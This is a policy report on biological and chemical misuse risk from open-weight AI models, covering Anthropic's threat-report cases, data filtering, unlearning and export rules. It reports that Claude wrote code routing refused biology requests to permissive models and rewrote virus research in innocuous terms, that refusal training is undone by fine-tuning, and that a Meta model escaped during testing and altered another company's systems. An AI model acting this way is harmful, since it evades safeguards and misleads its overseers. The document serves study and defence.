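It is hard to say whether the power did any good in this case. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic thought the response unwarranted. The Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of the experts used open models for similar work. Their argument was about hacking,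 and nothing public connects the order to CBRN weapons.

The episode also strengthens the argument about concentrated power, since customers lost a product overnight because of a letter that gave no explanation. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the episode an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. A hospital or ministry outside the United States might reasonably decide afterwards to run an open-weight model, even a weaker one. If many do, frequent withdrawals will weaken control over access, because fewer users will depend on models that can be withdrawn.

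### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September threat report is the best public evidence of how people try to use a closed model for dangerous biology. Anthropic believes no company had previously published evidence that its own service might be supporting biological weapons work. The report describes five cases, all involving professional scientists in places where the company doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic withholds the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

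| Subject of the research | What the filter did | Why the purpose was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests that led to the investigation | It could help vaccine research, but a military institute was to do the work |
| How a bird-flu virus adapts to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | It could give early warning of a natural pandemic or help someone start one |
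| How a family of viruses disables immune defences | Let a whole grant application through | The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could strengthen it |
| A catalogue of animal venoms | Let nearly everything through | The stated aim was new medicines, but some of the molecules could paralyse people |
| Redesigned toxins | Let nearly everything through | The work looked mostly medical, but the scientist wanted reports kept vague |

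In the mosquito-borne virus case, the filter worked as designed. The blocked grant application led investigators to a commercial platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May and told the authorities and other AI companies. It also worked with partners to take down the network behind the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days.

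The operator had also arranged to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the resulting documents, which described the changes to the virus in more innocent terms. So the filter kept the scientists from getting Claude's help with the original proposal, but it didn't stop the project and probably didn't cut them off from AI help altogether.

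The bird-flu case is the clearest success. The scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the filters on the stronger ones block this kind of work. Anthropic judges that the scientist got limited help, mostly clerical support with data analysis and study design. The company is assessing its own product, but its judgement fits its published test results, in which Sonnet 4 scored well below its stronger models.

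The filter did little in the other three cases. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the filter to keep novices away from known mass-casualty weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds or on weakening a virus. Claude Opus 5 drafted the entire grant application about immune defences in roughly an hour, including the hypothesis and the experimental design. Opus 5 also takes over when Fable 5's filter blocks a question. Anthropic concludes that no filter can separate good from bad purposes in advanced biology, and that companies will have to find out who their users are and keep at least basic records of use.

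#### Disagreement about intent

Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who read the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic, by contrast, does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence that Claude is bringing an attack closer.

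The published facts support Anthropic's more cautious reading. Hiding one's location is suspicious, but scientists in countries without access have to do it even for harmless work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Still, scientists can contribute to a weapons programme without knowing it. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet organisation Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

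Because Anthropic withheld the names, nobody outside the company can investigate further, and readers have to rely on a company that was preparing to go public that autumn. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, raised the broader objection that such companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight (Associated Press, carried by WDBO as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026).

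The cases involve trained scientists with laboratories, whereas most uplift studies and most of Anthropic's safeguards have focused on novices. Such scientists are also the people best able to run a downloaded model and retrain it on their own data. If the operator of the covert platform had used only open-weight models on private computers, Anthropic could not have detected the virus research or told the authorities about it.

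One of the report's conventional weapons cases gives a glimpse of this. A researcher in China was using Claude to build software for choosing targets in electronic warfare, and Anthropic noticed that the researcher also ran a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic knew about the second model only because the researcher had used it alongside Claude. It could ban the account, but it could not see or stop any later use of the self-hosted model.

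### Plots on record

Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the 27-model refusal test, also keeps a tracker of terrorist incidents. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI for operational help. These involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

We can't tell from the headline count how many of these cases involved CBRN weapons. Seventy deaths in 30 cases is an average of a little over two, which suggests that most of the attacks were conventional. Several cases could still have been CBRN plots that failed or that police stopped, since those would add to the case count without adding any deaths. "Linked to" is also a loose term that could cover both an attacker who asked a chatbot about train times and one who got help with a bomb.

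The count also doesn't separate open models from closed ones, and such a split would be hard to interpret. A popular chatbot will turn up in more plots than an obscure downloaded model because more people use it. Investigators also have more ways to discover that a suspect used a chatbot, since the company may hold an account and a record of the conversation even if the suspect has destroyed a phone. To find out about a self-hosted model, they generally need the computer it ran on, and the user may not have saved the conversations.

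The tracker shows that people planning violence do use AI, which some people doubted. It probably undercounts this use across all models, because cases become public only when somebody is caught, and often only at trial, months or years later. The undercount is probably largest for self-hosted models.

### What silence about open models implies

In October, Nathan Lambert argued that little public harm had followed the release of GLM-5.3. His argument depends on how likely harm was to become public. He was writing about hacking, where victims often notice an attack but may never learn which model the attacker used, if any. People who worry about open weights reply that the lack of known cases proves nothing, because a downloaded model leaves no record with a provider.

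A hypothetical example shows that both arguments are overstated. Suppose either two or 20 serious cases of misuse follow a release, and that the cases are independent. The table gives the chance that none is publicly linked to the model.

| Chance that any one case is tied to the model | No known case if there were 2 | No known case if there were 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 25% | About 1 in a million |
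| 1 in 50 | 96% | 67% |

If half of all cases come to light, the absence of any known case practically rules out 20 cases. If only one in 50 does, there would probably be no known cases whether the true number was 20 or the lower one. Someone who started out thinking the two numbers equally likely should then give the lower one a 59% chance, only slightly more than the original 50%. Lambert's evidence therefore supports his conclusion, but the support may be very weak.

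Because misuse may go undetected, we can learn little from the absence of recorded attacks, and that absence shouldn't make us more alarmed. If a critic treated both a known attack and the absence of one as proof of danger, no evidence could count against the critic's view.

People would notice a large chemical attack or an outbreak whatever software the attackers had used, so the absence of any such attack is evidence about successful misuse, but only weak evidence because such attacks are so rare. Failed attempts, early preparations and state programmes involving CBRN weapons are much easier to hide, and they would also give the earliest warning that open models were helping.

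Several kinds of evidence could help to settle the question without relying on records that don't exist:

- **Seized computers.** Police could routinely record whether suspects in terrorism cases had downloaded a model, whether someone had removed its safeguards, and what they had asked it. If Lambert is right, such models should turn up rarely or have contributed little. If his critics are right, they should turn up more often as the models improve.
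- **Hosted open models.** Companies that host open-weight models could publish reports like Anthropic's. These would show how often people ask open models for weapons help, although the most careful users would be missing.
- **Physical steps.** Suppliers of synthetic DNA, controlled chemicals and radioactive sources could report how many suspicious orders they get before and after a major release. A rise would not prove that a model caused it, but these records would exist whichever model the buyer used.
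- **Movement between models.** Closed developers could publish how often people they have blocked say they are switching to another model. Anthropic found one operator who had automated the switch. A large number of such cases would mean that closed safeguards mainly send determined users elsewhere.

Evidence from seized computers would probably be the most useful because it covers both open and closed models, though it would exclude anyone the police never catch.

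Researchers can also publish their predictions before an attack happens, which makes it harder for anyone to claim afterward that the attack confirmed what they had always said. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), which examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack of this kind may happen.

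The predictions are about how the first attack will happen, so a decade without an attack would leave them untested. Casper and colleagues therefore can't settle Lambert's question about whether open models are already doing harm. If an attack does happen, predictions about the model involved can be checked only if investigators can identify which one the attackers used. If the attackers hosted the model themselves, investigators may have only a damaged laptop to work from.

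## Whether dangerous knowledge can be kept out of published weights

Refusal training offers little lasting protection once a model's weights are public, because people can undo it with a little further training. Limiting the hazardous knowledge in the model would be a more durable safeguard. Developers can filter hazardous text out of the training data or try to remove that knowledge from a finished model. Filtering has held up better so far, but a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone provides.

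### Finding and removing hazardous text

A training set can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so developers use software to score each one and drop those that score above a chosen threshold. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, compared several ways of spotting text about CBRN weapons, from matching lists of names to prompting a large language model to classify the text. The large model did best on artificial test documents but cost too much to run on every document, so the researchers chose a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. When they added the large model as a second check, the filter stopped working, perhaps because real web pages differ from the artificial documents.

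The chosen filter reduced accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or harmless chemistry and biology. But the unfiltered model scored so little above chance that the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

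Any filter also removes harmless text, since a paper on a dangerous virus may explain how its vaccine works. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) reduced this loss by removing words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exams. Compared with unfiltered models, they did slightly worse in biology and about the same in other subjects.

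The effect grew with model size. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

A slight drop in a model's biology performance may matter a good deal to a virologist. Anthropic can exempt a vetted scientist from the filters around Claude, but a developer that publishes a model trained on filtered data gives everyone a model with the same gaps in knowledge.

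### The *Deep Ignorance* study

The best public test of filtering training data to reduce biological risk is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mostly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models had the same design and amount of training, and differed only in which documents the researchers had removed from the training data.

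A language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from a collection of biology papers. Software then flagged every document containing at least two of those terms. The stricter filter dropped all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller set used at the end. A milder version sent the flagged documents in the smaller set to a second model, which cleared about half of them. The two-stage method used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

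The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a second version of the test that didn't show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

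#### Resistance to retraining

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology papers. The models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which might resemble a harmless user's fine-tuning, quickly undid those safeguards but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

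O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is still modest in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. A full reversal would probably cost more, since the retrained models hadn't caught up, but even ten times as much would not deter a serious attacker.

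Getting the right text to retrain a model may be harder than paying for the computing. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection that other researchers had already assembled. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and assembling truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This would stop many novices, but not a state laboratory with its own documents. The obstacle would disappear for everyone if somebody published a suitable collection or a retrained model.

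In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins. The missing sequences were easy to get because they are in public databases, and retraining on them restored nearly all of the lost performance for at most about $80 in computing, even in the largest model.

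#### What a larger model might work out

*Deep Ignorance* used factual questions to test models that are small by current standards. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but a model that reasons well might reconstruct the missing knowledge from ordinary science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an open question.

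Filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to Bengio and colleagues. Leaving out toxic text, for example, doesn't reliably produce a model that resists being made toxic. This is fairly good news for reducing biological risk, which depends on a lot of precise knowledge.

### Supplying the missing information

Filtering failed when O'Brien and colleagues gave the models the information they lacked. The researchers had another AI model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then included the relevant abstract in the prompt with each question. The filtered models answered well, much as the unfiltered one did. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material, did prevent this. But no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied documents.

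A web search can supply documents in the same way, so a developer can't assume a model lacks an ability because its weights lack the facts. A closed service could at least restrict which sources its model searches, but people who run an open-weight model choose its search tools themselves.

But the experiment probably overstates how well a filtered model would cope on its own. The researchers wrote questions that a non-expert could easily answer given the abstract, and they gave the model the right abstract instead of making it search. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and models may too. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models. If they are right, filtering would protect least against requests for a fact on a single page, and more against requests that require choosing among many papers or diagnosing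 a failed experiment.

Kyle O'Brien, the study's lead author, now worries that the paper was too optimistic. In 2025 he and his coauthors argued that letting a model search would add little danger because people could use the search engine themselves. O'Brien (2026) thinks this gave too much weight to the chatbots of the time. He says he can write code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments. He thinks a robust safeguard would also have to stop a model from reasoning about hazardous material it is given. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve.

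### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had a less encouraging result with its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues report that the company reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performed about as well on general tests but had not had its biology text halved. They trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests, and expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but it didn't. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

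This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because halving the text on a subject is very different from removing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 documents explain a fact and a model needs to see 20 of them to learn it. Halving leaves 100, which is still enough, while a filter that catches 95% leaves ten, which is probably too few. OpenAI also reduced biology text in general, whereas O'Brien and colleagues targeted the material their test covered. The comparison was designed to measure the effect of halving, so it is poor evidence about the CBRN filters.

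The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained matched models, so they could attribute their result to filtering with more confidence. The tests differed too. OpenAI's included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which depends partly on general reasoning, while *Deep Ignorance* mostly tested recall.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that since halving the biology text reduced gpt-oss's performance so little, an attacker who put the missing half back might not gain much either. That is plausible for ordinary biology but doesn't cover the hazardous material that OpenAI filtered out. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend on details of how a developer does it, which few developers publish.

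### Making a model forget

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. It would take much less compute than training again from scratch, but the results have been poor. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of these methods often report that they withstand retraining on thousands of examples, but other researchers' tests find that even the best fail after several hundred steps of retraining. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

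One likely reason is that many methods suppress a model's answers without removing the knowledge behind them, as studies cited in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) suggest. Testing is also weak. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that standard tests can miss severe damage to safe knowledge closely related to the removed subject, such as the biology a vaccine researcher needs. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that researchers have tested dozens of proposed defences against retraining in such different ways that nobody can tell which are best, and it offers a common set of tests.

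Newer work intervenes during training to try to keep the model from learning a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training text, then used some of them at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows their results for a model of about one billion parameters. The first two columns show how much worse the model became than an unfiltered model at predicting correct answers, and the last shows how much medical text it then needed to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

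| Method | Damage in medicine | Damage in biology | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering words and phrases | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

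Unlearning looked best before retraining but was among the easiest methods to undo, so a developer that tested only the model it was about to publish would have chosen the wrong method. Suppression during training lasted about 20 times as long as filtering alone and did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than unlearning. But it still lasted only two million tokens of retraining, roughly as much text as 15 books. On medical exam questions, suppression's advantage over filtering words and phrases had disappeared by the end of the longest retraining.

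Another approach confines hazardous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. In a small test, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia and preserved more of its other knowledge than filtering did. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses removable modules to get the equivalent of many filtered models from one training run. A developer could in principle publish the model without the hazardous part and offer the complete version to vetted scientists as a closed service. That would ease the problem for virologists, but only for those the developer agrees to vet.

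### What leading developers have done

Some developers of leading open models filter their training text, but they publish little about it. OpenAI filtered the training text for gpt-oss, and Google and Meta have mentioned filtering for earlier open models. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no major developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. By August 2026, Casper and colleagues still knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it for misuse before release.

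Reflection AI filtered personal data and sexual content out of the training text for Beam but put off filtering for specific harms until future models. Z.ai helped write a risk framework, published in November 2026, that describes filtering as one of the more durable defences for open weights, though not a complete one (Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

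The makers of two well-known open models for specialised biology have gone further. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, and that those of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most prominent recent language model with targeted filtering, but the filtering was aimed at hacking. The company filtered the training text and also removed material on cyberattacks from the practice tasks used later in training, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would raise the absolute limit of hacking ability. O'Brien thinks the results on Moonshot's own tests look weak, and says one could plausibly accuse the company of "safetywashing", or making a product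 look safer than it is.

No leading open-weight language model is publicly known to use unlearning or tamper-resistant training against CBRN misuse. O'Brien thinks developers have only just begun to invest in filtering, the simplest method, and have neglected research into anything stronger. Developers' reluctance is partly understandable, because the stronger methods have mostly failed independent tests or been tried only on small models.

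## Rules and practices for releasing open models

Safeguards inside published weights don't last, so the decision to publish matters more than anything a developer can do afterwards. Most developers still make that decision alone. EU law requires the makers of the largest models, open or closed, to assess serious risks, and the EU's code of practice includes CBRN weapons among those risks. The US government reviews some new models before release, but only for hacking ability and only if the developer agrees. It has reportedly exempted open-weight models. China has drafted export controls that exempt technology already released as open source.

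### How developers decide

The same model can pass one developer's release rules and fail another's. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both a fixed danger threshold and rival open models, whereas Reflection AI asked whether Beam would add materially to the danger from comparable open models. A new model that only matched Kimi K3 in virology would pass Reflection AI's rule but might fail OpenAI's, because Kimi K3 may have already reached the level OpenAI calls High. Moonshot AI's aim for Kimi K3.1 Pro was to avoid raising the absolute limit of hacking ability, which a model could meet regardless of its virology capabilities.

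Some developers have published very little that outsiders can use to assess their models. In 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, as CFG pointed out, and Mistral had a framework for moderating requests but no further tests of capability. CFG wants government institutes to set common thresholds because formal international standards take too long to write, but the institutes have different priorities. Britain's concentrates on the most advanced models, while Singapore's has focused more on how people apply AI.

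### Z.ai's two-week delay

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws but had not intended to make it so much better at exploiting them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 54.4% on a test of building working attacks, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor.

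The two-week delay before the weights came out gave defenders a short head start on repairing flaws that attackers could use. Z.ai also began offering to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. That total doesn't show how many flaws the projects repaired during the delay.

Z.ai held back only the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and paying customers could use the model through the company's own service from the start. Z.ai acknowledged that, after publication, it couldn't control how people would modify or use the model. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have a registration requirement with no end date for organisations that want to use their most capable hacking models. Z.ai's delay was also only slightly longer than a rival's had just been. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot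 announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July.

Two weeks is far too short to prepare defences against CBRN risks, so the main value of a delay would be the chance to cancel the release if testers found something alarming. A delay with a fixed end date gives that protection only if it can be extended after a bad result.

### The American order on voluntary review

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their "advanced cyber capabilities". A developer can ask whether its new model qualifies and, if it does, can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.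 The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in its section on the review authorises a mandatory licence for developing or publishing a model.

The order doesn't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that could help a novice with virology but was mediocre at hacking would therefore fall outside the review. Much of the rest of the order is about repairing government and private computer systems, including a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The order has no similar measures for biology, such as screening purchases of synthetic DNA.

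It doesn't mention open weights either, though its clause ruling out licences covers "publication". The exemption for open-weight models came later. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed people familiar with the policy who said the review would not apply to them. Reuters had reported much the same a day earlier. The administration finalised the framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders had only anonymous accounts of who was exempt.

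The exemption for open-weight models is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a review before release is most useful when the developer can't undo the release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from the same tests.

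There are two partial defences. The first is that open models have so far been somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, and foreign developers would probably not volunteer their models anyway. The second is that the government can test an open-weight model after publication, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, though by then it can only warn people if the result is bad.

### Export controls and published weights

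Export controls restrict the transfer of listed goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign people. According to Lawfare, the order that made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first U.S. use of such controls on an AI model rather than chips. The order could work because Anthropic controlled access to both models.

American export rules generally don't cover published weights, because they generally exempt technology that is already public with no limit on passing it on. A January 2025 rule put the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations on the control list, but it excluded published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* calls the rule largely symbolic because every open-weight model qualified for the exclusion. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the wider regulation that contained this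 rule.

The government could change the exclusion. Its export rules already make an exception to it for certain computer files used to make gun parts, which stay controlled even when someone posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous weights would be legally simple to write but hard to enforce, since copies would already exist in many countries.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". A useful chokepoint is something that an attacker needs and that a company subject to American law controls. Before the weights are published, the developer is such a chokepoint. Afterwards, the possible chokepoints are the sites that distribute the weights, the cloud companies that rent out computers to run them, and the chipmakers.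 Controls at these points would not help against someone who already has both the weights and the hardware to run them.

A model's answers raise a separate problem for export law. Just Security has argued that leading models can probably generate technical information that the law restricts, although the law was written for single transfers between known parties. The problem is worse for a self-hosted model, because the answer comes from the user's own computer and nothing crosses a border, whereas a company whose model answers a foreign customer may be exporting something.

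Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that export controls intended to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. For example, a company might avoid discussing a worrying test result with foreign specialists because it fears breaking the law.

American courts might object to requiring a licence to publish weights. The *Progressive* case raised a similar question about whether a judge could stop an article. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. In 1965 the Supreme Court required such protections in film censorship. A state that licensed films had to decide quickly, go to court itself if it wanted to block a film, and allow a prompt ruling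 by a judge. A review of weights could likewise have a short deadline and allow publication unless the government persuaded a court to block it.

### The EU's AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two requirements if it also publishes the weights and basic information about the model's design and use. The European Commission reads this exemption narrowly, so a licence that makes large companies ask for separate permission, for example, doesn't qualify.

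The exemption doesn't apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Whether or not the weights are public, the developer must then test the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce its serious risks, and report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, includes CBRN weapons among the risks. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral, but not Meta or any leading Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's duties in some other way.

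A threshold based on computing power is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token. A model of that design could be trained on about 42 trillion tokens in its main training before reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, though later training would add to the count. An efficient model can therefore be very capable while staying close to the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

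Specialised biology models are a bigger gap in the rules because many are small. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Of 375 biological AI tools surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards. Most debate over release rules concerns general-purpose language models, and a rule designed for those may not cover biology tools at all.

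The Act gives the Commission power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties cover uses such as hiring and medical devices and are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

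The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but developers cannot recall weights they have already published. Its guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a hobbyist who does so and posts the altered copy takes on none of a provider's duties.

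The EU's rules mainly affect what a developer does before publishing a model. That is the right time to act, but much depends on how strictly the Commission judges the assessments. CFG worries that closed models could get rigorous scrutiny while developers release similar open ones with minimal oversight.

### China's draft export controls

China's leaders have encouraged open models, but always with conditions. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI. Some observers took this as a promise that open releases would continue, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that Xi's next point was about risk, security and control. He thinks the government knows that the two aims can conflict, insists on both, and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

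Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. The most restrictive option was to bar public release.

The draft that followed on 16 October was milder. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in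 advance until a final list takes effect.

Because of the exemption, the draft would not affect models people have already downloaded. For a new model, simplified licensing might still let officials object before the weights come out, depending on how the ministry applies it. Open releases have continued so far, with Moonshot publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

The Chinese draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API. The American order in June cut foreigners off from two hosted models, which is almost the reverse. The Chinese arrangement makes more sense for preventing misuse, because a company can monitor only the people who use its own service.

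### Countries that rely on open models

Governments that can't afford to train a leading model have a lot to lose if the United States or China restricts open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside those two countries. Fifty are language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they were built, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and four did both. More than half of the 40 therefore depended on open weights.

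In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described Beijing's draft as a potential shift in China's long support for open-weight models, with implications for "AI sovereignty" (a country's ability to run AI under its own control). For many countries, the alternative to open-weight models is a closed service that a foreign government can switch off. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the American order against Anthropic and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen.

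American restrictions alone might not reduce the supply of open models. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI when developers worldwide publish and adapt models. If American companies stopped publishing, these governments would probably build on Chinese models instead. According to Sharma, that brings its own dependence, and the free weights resemble Huawei's telecoms strategy of selling products around a cheap core. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep it but still relies on a foreign company for the next version.

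The strength of the objection depends on which models a rule restricts. A model that answers tax questions in a less common language doesn't need expert virology, so a rule that restricted only models with serious CBRN ability, and let developers publish filtered versions, might do such projects little harm. The harm would be much greater if the rule covered most of the best general models.

### Duties on hosting sites and cloud companies

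MacCarthy wants the United States to review every highly capable model, open or closed, American or foreign, and to ban those that fail. He opposes banning models simply for being open. The government would enforce each ban by acting against hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The usual objection to a ban is that weights spread around the world within minutes, so it would stop only law-abiding companies. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and other things that criminals can still get, and that pushing a model underground makes it less attractive to ordinary users. This argument is fair for casual misuse but much weaker for CBRN weapons, where one determined group with one saved copy may be enough.

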